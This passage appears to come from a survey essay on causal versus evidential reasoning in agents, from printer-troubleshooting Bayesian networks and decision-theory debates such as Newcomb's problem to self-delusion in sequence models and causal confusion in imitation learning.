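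When repairs overlap and there is a single fault, the rule with recalculation never costs more than four times the minimum. This matches Lín's limit, so no better guarantee is possible. Practical results can be far better. On the nine printer models, the average cost was 2.5% above the minimum. There is also a fast exact solution for independent faults, even when several occur at once.

### Printer models from experts

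The nine models came from a joint project of Aalborg University and Hewlett-Packard. Finn Jensen, Claus Skaanning and their colleagues built a separate network for each kind of complaint, such as "light print". A typical network had about 30 repair actions and 15 questions. *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Bayesian-Network Troubleshooters* (Skaanning, 2013; first presented in 2000) reports that the collection had grown to about 200 networks for four printers. Printer experts with no prior knowledge of Bayesian networks wrote them using a special editing program.

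The project dropped the assumption that repairs always work, since a customer may seat a new network card badly without noticing. Experts estimated how likely an action was to cure a fault if done properly, how likely the customer was to do it properly, and how likely the necessary parts were to be in order, and the program multiplied these three probabilities. The cost of a step combined time, money, the risk of breaking something else and a score for "insult", because experienced users resent being asked whether the printer is on.

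Choosing the right network could be difficult because customers often cannot tell apart spots, bands and stripes on a page. Vomlel and Skaanning's *Troubleshooting with Simultaneous Models* covers the case of a user who can describe the problem only vaguely. The project's first solution was to combine easily confused complaints in one larger network.

The experts gave many of their probabilities from effect to cause. For light print, they estimated how often the toner cartridge was responsible (17.9% of the time in one example) and, when it was, how often it was empty and how often it was defective. Skaanning found that estimating in this direction was easier for people who had spent years starting from complaints. MYCIN's designers had collected their rules in the same direction.

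Some arrows in the finished networks point from effect to cause. This happens when a question concerns a possible cause of the trouble, such as whether Hewlett-Packard made the toner cartridge. The brand may influence whether the cartridge is faulty, but the editing program draws the arrow from the fault to the answer and converts the probabilities to match. This does no harm because the troubleshooting program only asks about the brand and never changes it. If it treated the brand as something it could change, it would predict that switching brands has no effect on whether the cartridge is faulty.

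For each action, the experts instead had to supply the probability that it would solve the problem if a given fault was present. These probabilities directly describe the results of interventions, so the printer systems could choose sensible repairs without a causal arrow for every link, as long as someone who knew printers had specified what each repair would do.

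## Whether an agent that reasons only from evidence must fail

Since the 1970s philosophers have disputed whether a rational agent needs causal information to choose its actions. One side holds that ordinary conditional probabilities, the kind an agent already uses for diagnosis, are enough. If that is right, the arguments from repair and planning do not show that an agent must separate causes from evidence.

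### The two rules

Evidential decision theory comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Eells (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory*, a paper from the mid-1980s, describes the idea as looking for the action whose performance would be the best evidence that things will turn out well. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the formula for a world that could be in one of two states, S₁ or S₂:

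```
V(A)  =  P(S₁ | A) × D(S₁ & A)  +  P(S₂ | A) × D(S₂ & A)
```

A is an action, D(S & A) is the desirability, or utility, of doing A when the world is in state S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A. A state therefore gets more weight if the action is evidence for it, whether or not the action influences it.

One attraction of the rule is that it uses only well-understood ideas. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that probabilistic independence has an exact definition, while philosophers still disagree about what a cause is.

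Causal decision theory arose in reply. Armendt, a philosopher who defends it, counts four versions from between 1976 and 1981. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which first appeared in 1978, start from the thought that a person weighing an action should ask what would happen if they did it. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, writes their formula like this:

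```
U(A)  =  Σ  P(A □→ Sᵢ) × D(Sᵢ)
```

Here the Sᵢ are the possible outcomes, Σ is the sum over them, and A □→ Sᵢ means "if I were to do A, Sᵢ would happen".

Such sentences can be read in more than one way. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about sleeping eight hours. We might say that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. That reasons back from a later event to an earlier one. Read in the same way, "if the needle stood at not-empty, there would be fuel in the tank" sounds true. Gibbard and Harper need a reading that holds the past fixed, and the paper allows them to stipulate one, though it rejects their conclusion.

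The philosopher David Lewis published another version in 1981. It avoids these sentences by putting the causal information into the states:

```
U(A)  =  Σ  P(K) × D(K & A)
```

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", which *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, quoting Lewis, defines as a maximally specific statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The probability is P(K), not P(K | A), so being a sign of a favorable K does not raise the action's value.

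When the driver's gauge reads empty, either the tank already has fuel, and will have it whatever the driver does (probability 0.174), or it is dry and will have fuel only if the driver fills it (0.826). Suppose having fuel is worth 100 and filling up costs 10. Filling then scores 90 in both cases. Pushing the needle scores 0.174 × 100 = 17.4, the same as driving on.

### The patient who stays at home

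Lewis objected that evidential decision theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent following the theory would choose actions because they are evidence of good outcomes, even outcomes it cannot influence.

Brian Skyrms gave a medical example in 1980 that Pearl discusses in his book *Causality*. People who visit the doctor are more often seriously ill than people who don't, so a patient who reasons only from evidence could stay at home to make serious illness less probable. By the same reasoning, nobody should hurry to work, because hurrying is a sign of having overslept. This reasoning would also discourage repairs, since attempting almost any repair is a sign that something is broken.

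Some invented figures for 1,000 people show how the calculation goes wrong.

| | Visit the doctor | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| In pain | 180, of whom 72 are seriously ill | 20, of whom 8 are seriously ill |
| Not in pain | 80, of whom 2 are seriously ill | 720, of whom 18 are seriously ill |
| Everyone | 260, of whom 74 are seriously ill | 740, of whom 26 are seriously ill |

Suppose that the patient's loss from the illness is 100 if untreated and 40 if treated, and that a visit adds a loss of 5. An evidential agent who looks only at the bottom row finds that the probability of illness is 74/260 = 0.285 for people who visit and 26/740 = 0.035 for people who stay at home. The expected loss is 0.285 × 40 + 5 = 16.4 for visiting and 0.035 × 100 = 3.5 for staying at home, so the agent stays at home.

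A causal agent with the same information recognizes that a visit neither causes the illness nor cures it before the doctor acts, so it uses a probability of 0.1 either way. The expected loss is 0.1 × 40 + 5 = 9 for visiting and 10 for staying at home, so the agent visits the doctor.

### Knowing one's own motives

The evidential patient in this calculation knows whether they are in pain but has not used that information. Of people in pain, 40% are seriously ill, compared with 2.5% of the rest, and within each group the rate is the same for those who visit and those who stay at home. Once the patient takes the pain into account, the decision to visit adds no information about the illness.

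| What the patient knows | P(ill), visiting or not | Expected cost of visiting | Expected cost of staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pain | 0.4 | 21 | 40 |
| Not in pain | 0.025 | 6 | 2.5 |

The evidential patient now seeks care when in pain and otherwise stays home, as the causal patient would. Philosophers call this reply the "tickle" defense, after the imaginary tickle by which an agent would recognize its hidden state.

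But there may be no pain and no tickle. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has something that does the same work, namely knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. His argument, as Huttegger presents it, goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a hidden state and an action go together only because they share a cause.
2. That cause can lead a rational person to the action in only one way, by giving them beliefs and desires that make the action look best.
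3. The agent knows what its beliefs and desires are.
4. Given those, the action is no further evidence about the cause, or about the hidden state.

The probabilities P(S | A) are then the same for every action, so the two formulas agree. In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells claims that the evidential rule, applied this way, selects the same actions as causal decision theory in general, including in the supposed counterexamples.

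Critics have attacked most of the steps. People are often wrong about their motives, and it is unclear which beliefs the argument is about. Jeffrey thought it was about the agent's beliefs at the end of deliberation. But an agent whose choices are correlated with the state of the world learns something each time it notices which way it is leaning. That changes the expected values, which can change which way it leans. Huttegger reports that Skyrms examined this loop and found that it does not reliably bring the two theories together. Huttegger drops an assumption that Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey, and gets agreement in many more cases. In his models the theories conflict only when an agent expects to carry out its choices imperfectly.

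That exception is an old problem. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) discusses Bas van Fraassen's example of two prisoners. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept quiet. They are so alike that each takes his own choice as evidence of the other's. Once a prisoner knows his own motives, his choice is no longer evidence of the other's, so an evidential prisoner informs, as a causal one would. The difficulty returns if each might slip, deciding to inform and then keeping quiet or the reverse, and their slips are correlated too. Because a slip does not come from a prisoner's beliefs and desires, self-knowledge cannot remove this correlation, and keeping quiet is again evidence that the other prisoner will keep quiet.

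In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (2022, first published in 1986) rest their defense on assumptions about rational deliberation instead of assumptions about common causes. One of their assumptions about deliberation is that slips are random with respect to the outcome. They argue that an agent who expects its deliberation to be overridden to preserve the correlation should doubt that decision theory applies to its problem at all. Armendt grants this for an agent whose action is inevitable. But slips can depend on the outcome without making any action inevitable, and then the agent still has a choice to make and the evidential rule still gets it wrong. I think Armendt has the stronger argument, at least for anyone who already agrees that informing was the right choice.

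### Which event the agent conditions on

In 1994, Glymour and Meek, who worked on causal graphs, proposed in *Conditioning and Intervening* that the dispute was largely misplaced. They argued that it depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes them as saying that the two camps disagree about whether an intervention occurs when somebody decides, not about the norms of choice.

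Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the proposal with people who take a medicine. Some take it because they are generally careful about their health, so taking it is a sign of other healthy habits. Others take it because an experimenter pays them to, and the payment has nothing to do with their habits. On Glymour and Meek's view, everyone can use Jeffrey's formula. It gives the causal theorist's answer to someone who sees their own decision as resembling the payment, and the evidential theorist's answer to someone who sees their decision as a product of their habits.

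The fuel gauge example fits this analysis. The agent in the first section conditioned on the needle's final position. If it instead conditions on "I push the needle", treated as a separate variable independent of the fuel level, the probability of fuel stays at 0.174.

| Action | Evidential rule, conditioning on where the needle ends up | Evidential rule, conditioning on the driver's own act | Causal rule |
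|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Push the needle | 98.7 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Drive on | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |

An evidential agent fills the tank if it describes its actions properly. The repair examples therefore show that an agent has to represent finding a value and setting it as different events. They do not show which of the two theories is right, because both allow for that difference.

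Unless the agent has records of its own pushes, though, it has to assume that pushing is unrelated to the fuel level. This means assuming that the push does not affect the tank and that nothing affects both the tank and the decision to push. It is hard to see why anyone who had not tried pushing would believe this except on causal grounds, even though an evidential theorist can call it a belief about probabilities.

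### Causes as what a decision can affect

Around the same time, the debate's central question arose in artificial intelligence as a practical problem. Managing a system requires predicting the effects of actions, so Heckerman and Shachter (2013) set out to combine causal modeling with decision analysis in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, first presented in 1994. Their fuller account, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), starts from what an agent can choose rather than taking "cause" or "intervention" as given.

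They did not start from interventions because we have to know something about causes before we can say which actions are interventions. Suppose we want to know whether wealth makes a person happy, and we make somebody wealthy by giving them money they know is stolen. For most people, that knowledge would affect their happiness directly, so this would not be an intervention on wealth alone.

Their definition of cause builds on a simpler notion, unresponsiveness. A variable is "unresponsive" to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it would take the same value whatever the agent chose. It is unresponsive "in states limited by" a second variable if the decision cannot change it without also changing the second. The causes of a variable, with respect to a decision, are a smallest set of other variables that limits it in this way.

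The definition recovers the direction of the arrow between tank and gauge. Take the decision whether to fill the tank:

| State of the world | If the driver does not fill up | If the driver fills up |
|---|---|---|
| Tank empty, gauge works | No fuel, reads empty | Fuel, reads not-empty |
| Tank empty, gauge stuck on empty | No fuel, reads empty | Fuel, reads empty |
| Tank empty, gauge stuck on not-empty | No fuel, reads not-empty | Fuel, reads not-empty |
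| Fuel in tank | Fuel, reading depends on the gauge | Fuel, same reading |

The reading never changes unless the tank does, so the tank is a cause of the reading. In the second and third rows, the tank changes but the reading doesn't, so the reading is not a cause of the tank. If gauges never stuck, each would count as a cause of the other with respect to this decision. A second decision, whether to push the needle, would distinguish the two, since pushing it changes the reading but not the tank.

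What counts as a cause in this sense depends on which decisions are being considered. Heckerman and Shachter say that someone might believe sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to altering chromosomes at conception, but not with respect to an operation at birth. This differs from ordinary usage, though it may seem natural to a mechanic.

Their first theorem, that a variable unresponsive to a decision is also probabilistically independent of it, bears on the philosophers' dispute. (The converse fails. Someone who bets on a fair coin has an even chance of winning with heads or tails, yet the bet affects whether they win.) If the theorem holds for every decision, the patient's choice can never be a sign of illness, and managing the news is impossible. But the proof assumes that the choice gives no information about the state of the world, which an evidential theorist would question.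 That assumption is usually reasonable for a repair program whose designers decide what it takes its own actions to indicate, but the theorem does not refute someone who believes that their own choices are evidence about the state of the world.

### Recording whether a value was found or set

The statistician Philip Dawid reached a similar position using a different formalism. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), he adds a "regime indicator" for each variable that someone might set. For a treatment, the indicator has one value for giving it, another for withholding it, and a third, written ∅, for leaving the choice to whatever normally determines it. Data usually come from the third regime, but the decision-maker wants to know about the other two.

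Dawid's chapter *Seeing and Doing* insists that, as a matter of logic, nothing connects them. A system could behave in any way at all once somebody interferes with it. To get from observation to action, the analyst has to assume that some particular probability stays the same across regimes, and to have reasons for thinking so. The gauge has one probability that does and one that doesn't:

| Probability | Nobody has interfered | Somebody set the variable after the bar, without having looked |
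|---|---|---|
| P(reads not-empty \| fuel) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| P(fuel \| reads not-empty) | 0.987 | 0.8 |

A driver can use the first row to predict what the gauge will show after a fill. Dawid can state all of this without saying that the tank causes the reading, and he warns against giving the arrows in his graphs any causal meaning beyond the independences they encode.

In his example of someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache, the decision has no probability because it is up to the person deciding. So there is no P(S | A) of the kind Jeffrey's formula requires, only a separate distribution of outcomes for each action, and the question of what the person's own choice is evidence of cannot arise.

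It does come up for other people's choices. Patients who chose a treatment may already have differed from those who did not, so Dawid distinguishes the treatment a patient intended to take from the one they received. He later drops the intended treatment from his graphs. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects that this leaves no way to express, for example, how much the treatment helped the people who took it. The intention is useful for much the same reason as the pain in the doctor example, because it already contains the information we would otherwise get from the choice.

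### When the choice itself is a sign

The two theories still give different answers when the choice is correlated with a hidden state and nothing the agent knows accounts for the correlation. In a variant of the gauge example, 250 of 1,000 drivers whose gauges read empty push the needle, and these happen to be people who look after their cars. Of these 250, 100 have fuel, compared with 74 of the other 750. The filling stations are shut. Having fuel is worth 100, and the effort of pushing the needle subtracts 1. By the evidential rule, pushing is worth 0.4 × 100 − 1 = 39 and leaving the needle alone is worth 9.9. By the causal rule, pushing is worth 16.4 and leaving it alone 17.4.

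In this example, "I push the needle" is a separate variable, but the evidential agent still pushes it. Eells would reply that drivers know whether they look after their cars, and for most drivers that knowledge is probably enough to keep them from pushing the needle. An agent that did not know this about itself could not avoid the mistake in this way.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is designed to block the way out. A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, Huttegger calculates an evidential value of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Causal theorists accept this arithmetic but answer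 that the money is already there or not, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. Evidential theorists accept that arithmetic too, but answer that people who take one box generally leave with a million, and people who reason like causal theorists generally do not.

Each theory has awkward cases. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a choice between two bets on P, the proposition that the past has already determined that you will take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false, while the second wins $1 or loses $10 in the same cases. Anyone who takes the first bet is therefore certain to lose $1, and anyone who takes the second is certain to win $1. A causal agent still takes the first, because it cannot change the past and the first bet is $9 better whether P is true or false. Defenders of causal decision theory could reply that someone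 certain of such a proposition has no real choice, but Eells and Sober said something similar about slips, and Armendt did not accept it.

Armendt himself considers a less exotic difficulty, due to Eells and William Harper. A reliable predictor has forecast whether you will choose C, and the payoffs are these:

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor did not forecast C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
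| C | 4 | 2 |

The causal rule's recommendation depends on your initial probability that the predictor forecast C. It recommends B if that probability is below 1/3, C if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if it is above 1/2. Yet B is the only choice you would still be happy with after making it. Someone about to take A, for example, can infer that the predictor probably did not forecast C, and would then prefer B. Eells and Harper saw this as a flaw in the causal rule. Armendt replies that an agent should use whatever it learns from its own deliberation, and should act on its existing beliefs if it has learned nothing.

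*The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) proposes a compromise in which an agent ignores evidence from its action that the world is good in ways it cannot control, but considers evidence that the action itself is in a position to do some good.

### Paying not to look

The argument from planning assumed that finding things out is useful. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers expected utility. Write e for the possible results of an observation and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of an action a once the agent knows the result:

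```
Choose now:         the largest value, over all a, of   Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)
Look, then choose:  Σ P(e) × (the largest value, over all a, of  EU(a | e))
```

An agent that chooses now has to pick one action for all results, while an agent that looks first can pick the best action for each result. At worst, that is the action it would have chosen anyway, so the value on the second line is never smaller than the value on the first. It is larger when some result would lead the agent to choose a different action.

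A driver who decides without checking the dipstick fills the tank, which has a value of 90. A driver who checks first drives on if the dipstick is wet and fills the tank if it is dry, for an expected value of 0.174 × 100 + 0.826 × 90 = 91.7. Checking is therefore worth 1.7 if it is free. The value of the headlight test in the previous section came from the same comparison.

The proof needs several assumptions:

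- Looking costs nothing and does not change the world or the available actions.
- The agent expects to revise its probabilities by conditioning, and then to choose the best action.
- The decision to look is not itself evidence about the hidden state.
- The action the agent goes on to choose is not evidence about it either.

Either of the last two can cause an evidential agent to fail, but they are harmless to a causal agent because it ignores such evidence when it chooses.

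If visits were free, a patient who knows only the bottom row of the table of visits would still calculate an expected cost of 11.4 for visiting and 3.5 for staying at home. The patient would pay up to 7.9 to avoid a free examination, because they treat agreeing to one as evidence that they are ill. A repair program that treated its own decision to run a test as evidence of a fault would avoid testing for the same reason. As before, a patient who also knows whether they are in pain does not make this mistake.

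The other failure is harder to fix. Suppose the agent facing Newcomb's predictor can look into the opaque box before choosing. Once it has looked, the evidential rule also favors taking both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. An evidential agent can foresee that it would take both boxes after looking, and that the predictor will probably have expected this and left the opaque box empty. Looking is then worth $101,000 to the agent and not looking is worth $900,000, so it would pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed.

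The evidential agent weights each result by P(e | a), not by the P(e) used in the proof. These weights change with the action, so choosing separately for each result no longer guarantees at least as good an average. A causal agent would take both boxes whether or not it looked, so it would pay nothing to avoid looking. Many philosophers object to the evidential rule because it recommends paying to stay ignorant. Its defenders can point out that, with this predictor, agents who pay a modest sum to keep the box closed still tend to end up richer than those who look.

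## Agents that take their own actions as evidence, 1998–2026

A robot that cannot see everything around it has to revise its beliefs each time it acts. If it revises them in the wrong way, it can mistake its own action for evidence about the world, as the patient who stays at home does. By the 1990s, planning researchers had a method that avoids this mistake, but the mistake reappeared when engineers began to train agents on records of what people had done.

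### Changing and observing in one formula

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, consider a robot finding its way around an office building. It sometimes overshoots when it turns, and sometimes mistakes one kind of junction for another. Their framework, the partially observable Markov decision process, describes such a problem with two sets of probabilities (and a reward for each action in each state):

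- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

The robot's belief b gives a probability b(s) to every state. After it does a and observes o, its new belief is:

```
b′(s′)  =   O(s′, a, o)   ×   Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s)   ÷   P(o | a, b)
            observation        change
```

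The sum over all earlier states s gives the probability of each state the world may be in after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that fit the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In one of their examples, a robot moves along a row of four squares, with a goal on the third. The robot can recognize the goal but can't tell the other squares apart. When it tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes west, unless a wall at either end of the row stops it. Suppose the robot starts on one of the three squares without the goal, tries to move east and does not see the goal.

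| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After the change, before the observation | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After the observation | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

For a pure sensing action, such as using a dipstick, T leaves every state unchanged, so the sum equals the old belief and the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning. For an action that changes the world and reveals nothing, O is the same in every state and cancels out. Scherl and Levesque had separate rules for these two kinds of action, but here every action goes through both steps. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish the two kinds because most actions both change the world and reveal something about it. A robot that stops to ask for directions also arrives later, and one that drives into a wall also learns that it was in a dead end.

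The planner values an action by averaging its reward over the states the agent believes possible. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this does not reward the agent just for believing that things are going well, because its beliefs come from a correct model and so match how often it really is in each state. But if a designer estimated the transition probabilities T for the driver's car from gauges nobody had touched, the same formula would favor pushing the needle.

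### Listening for the tiger

In their best-known example, an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which brings a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time.

An agent that opens a door immediately has an expected value of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. After one report, the other door is safe with probability 0.85, and opening it has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Two agreeing reports raise the probability to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.970.

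| What the agent has heard | Probability that the better door is safe | Value of opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | −45 |
| One report | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two reports that agree | 0.970 | +6.7 |

Two reports that disagree cancel out. In a version that goes on indefinitely, with later rewards counting for less, the best policy is to listen until one side has had two more reports than the other. That takes 2.7 reports on average, so the agent gains about 6.7 − 2.7 = 4 per tiger. If reports are right only 65% of the time, the agent should listen until the lead is five.

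Opening a door also puts the tiger behind a door chosen at random, so the agent no longer knows where it is. With only two moves left, the agent should therefore listen first, even if it is already nearly sure where the tiger is, because after opening a door it could do nothing useful with its last move except listen.

The exact algorithm became impractical above about 15 states and 15 observations, and a device with five components that each work or fail has 32 states. The method also requires someone to supply T and O.

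The formula has no term for how likely the agent was to choose action a. The action only selects which T and O to use, much as in Dawid's account, where the decision has no probability. So the agent cannot treat its own choice as evidence.

### A repair that looks like a diagnosis

A sequence model, such as a language model, has no such protection. It learns from sequences of actions and observations, predicting each item from everything before it. An engineer can turn the model into an agent by having it predict what an expert would do next and then carrying out the prediction. In the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed that this goes wrong if the expert knew something that the model cannot observe.

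Suppose either part A or part B of a device is faulty, with equal probability. An expert who can see the fault repairs the right part 90% of the time. Among 1,000 recorded jobs, the expert repaired part A 500 times, and A was faulty in 450 of them. Someone who watches the expert repair A should therefore be 90% confident that A was faulty.

A learner trained on these records cannot see the fault, so it picks a part at random, say A. If it then conditions on "A was repaired", as it would when watching the expert, it concludes with probability 0.9 that A was faulty. The correct probability is still 0.5, since the learner's choice had nothing to do with the fault. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In their example, an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and which holds a frog. The learner opens a box at random and is certain, before looking inside, that it has found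 the prize.

Write θ for the hidden fault, a for the action and o for what the learner observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are:

```
Own action as an observation:     P(θ | a, o)       ∝   P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
Own action as an intervention:    P(θ | do(a), o)   ∝   P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)
```

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be divided by its total over all values of θ. The intervention formula omits P(a | θ), the expert's tendency to choose a when the fault is θ. The learner can still learn about θ from the results of its action, through P(o | θ, a), but not from its choice of that action.

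The results may not correct the mistake. Suppose repairing the right part fixes the device only 80% of the time, and repairing the wrong part never does. The learner repairs A, the device still doesn't work, and the learner tries A again.

| | Probability that A is the fault: own repairs as observations | Own repairs as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| A repaired, device not yet tested | 0.900 | 0.500 |
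| One failed repair of A | 0.643 | 0.167 |
| Two failed repairs | 0.764 | 0.038 |
| Three failed repairs | 0.854 | 0.008 |

In the first column, the learner becomes more confident in its diagnosis with each further failure. Each failed repair lowers the odds of A by a factor of five, but the learner also counts its own choice of A as evidence, which raises the odds by a factor of nine. After one failure, a learner that imitates the expert using these odds would repair A again with probability 0.61, compared with 0.23 under the correct update.

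Ortega and colleagues ran a similar simulation with five slot machines. The best one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert, who knew which was best, played it 60% of the time. In two of three 20-round runs, a learner that conditioned on its own plays settled on the wrong machine. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. With these probabilities, even a losing play doubles the learner's odds that the machine it played is the best one, relative to any other machine. A learner that treated its plays as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each of its three runs. Six runs are too few to measure how often each learner fails, but the arithmetic would produce the same pattern in general.

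Omitting P(a | θ) is right only because the fault was there before the repair. If opening a box put the prize in it, the learner would be right to expect the prize. So the learner needs to know whether θ influences a or a influences θ, which it cannot determine from the records alone.

The delusion disappears if the learner can see whatever the expert saw, and it matters little if later observations quickly reveal the fault. It differs from the mistake that philosophers attribute to evidential decision theory, in which an agent's own choice is correlated with a hidden state. Here only the expert's choices are correlated with the hidden state. Ordinary conditioning on "I repaired A without having looked" would give the learner a probability of 0.5, but the expert's records contain no such cases.

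A language model's actions are the words it writes. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos, and the assistant agrees but soon says again that there are cheeseburgers. Most people who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have seen the menu, so a model that reads its own sentence as if such a person had written it will treat the sentence as evidence that the menu has cheeseburgers.

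### Teaching by what the expert would have done

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose changes the training. For the repair example, it would work like this:

1. Draw a fault at random and show it to the expert but not to the learner.
2. Let the learner predict which part the expert would repair, and choose its own repair at random according to that prediction.
3. Ask the expert which part they would repair at this point, and adjust the learner's prediction towards the answer. The learner gets neither credit nor blame for the repair it chose.
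4. Carry out the learner's repair, show it the result and continue from there.

They call the third step counterfactual teaching. Suppose the learner has repaired A and failed. Across many training runs, the expert would then choose A 23% of the time, the correct figure from the example. The learner learns to predict this figure without anyone writing down a causal graph, because its own actions in training were independent of the fault.

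The method needs an expert who is present and can see the fault. If the learner has only records, it may choose A where the expert chose B, and the record doesn't show what would have happened after A. Another record that starts with A may not show this either, because it may come from a device with a different fault. More records don't help, even if they include every possible sequence of events. Ortega and colleagues described learning from records alone as an open problem that would need assumptions about what the expert knew.

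### Imitators that copy the brake light

Imitation can also fail when the learner sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. The network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian in the road. It then scores well on new recordings, but on the road it fails to start braking when it should, because the light comes on only after it brakes.

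De Haan and colleagues used the brake light only as an illustration. In their experiments, they gave the learner its previous action as an extra input. Two of the tasks were simulated control problems, driving a car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop. The other three were Atari games, in which a small number on the screen showed the previous action. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

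All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. When they acted on their own, the networks that received the previous action as input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with this extra input played worse than the one without it, even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues used a realistic driving game to compare a network that received the car's past path with one that did not.

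| | With the car's past path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, but the difference in distance is hard to dismiss. Anyone choosing by a test on recordings would have picked the worse driver. For the same reason, a fault-finding program that matches experts' recorded repairs may still repair poorly.

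Their remedy is to experiment. They train a single network with an on-off switch for each input variable and set the switches at random during training, so the network learns a way of acting for every combination. They run the trained network with different settings and use the total reward from each run to estimate which variables should stay on. In the two control tasks, this found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of trial runs. A rival method needed about 1,500 runs to do equally well at hopping. In Pong, the network kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number.

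Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also worked for the control tasks, but not for the Atari games. Both approaches depend on separating the input into meaningful variables. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the hill-climbing task's variables together, performance fell.

Later work tried to reduce the need for experiments. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the case in which the misleading variable is known to be the previous action, so the learner can train from recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary only the state in which each demonstration starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable that influences the expert. So the learner needs either an experiment or some causal knowledge from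 outside the recordings.

### What a robust agent must have learned

These failures show that particular ways of learning can confuse causes with evidence. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind try to prove something more general, that any sufficiently capable agent must have learned what causes what. They consider an agent that still chooses well after someone changes its surroundings, provided it knows what changed. They prove that if the agent can cope with enough different changes, its choices determine a causal model of everything that affects its success.

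The theorem assumes the following:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that its payoff depends on. Predicting a gauge reading satisfies this condition, but repairing the gauge does not.
- The best decision depends on the circumstances, so that no single choice is always right.
- The agent chooses well after interventions on any variable in its surroundings, including variables it cannot see, and after random mixtures of such interventions.

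There are also rare exceptions, in which a cause has no effect on the expected payoff because its influences happen to cancel out.

An agent's choices can reveal its causal model, as the fuel gauge example shows. Suppose an agent bets on what a gauge will read, without seeing it. Somebody fills the tank with probability q, which the agent knows, and otherwise pushes the needle to empty. A filled tank makes the gauge read not-empty 95% of the time, so the probability of a not-empty reading is 0.95 × q. The agent should bet on "not-empty" once this exceeds 0.5, which happens at about q = 0.526. An onlooker who sees the agent switch its bet there can calculate 0.5/0.526 ≈ 0.95 and so recover the tank's effect on the gauge.

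An agent that had the causal arrow backwards would expect filling the tank not to move the needle. It would therefore use the rate at which untouched gauges read not-empty, 77%, and switch bets at q = 0.5/0.77 = 0.649. Whenever q was between 0.526 and 0.649, it would place the worse bet. The proof likewise works out the model's probabilities from the mixtures of interventions at which the best choice changes.

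A second theorem covers agents whose payoff falls slightly short of the best possible. The errors in the recovered model are then at most roughly proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Conversely, a third theorem shows that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find good policies after such changes.

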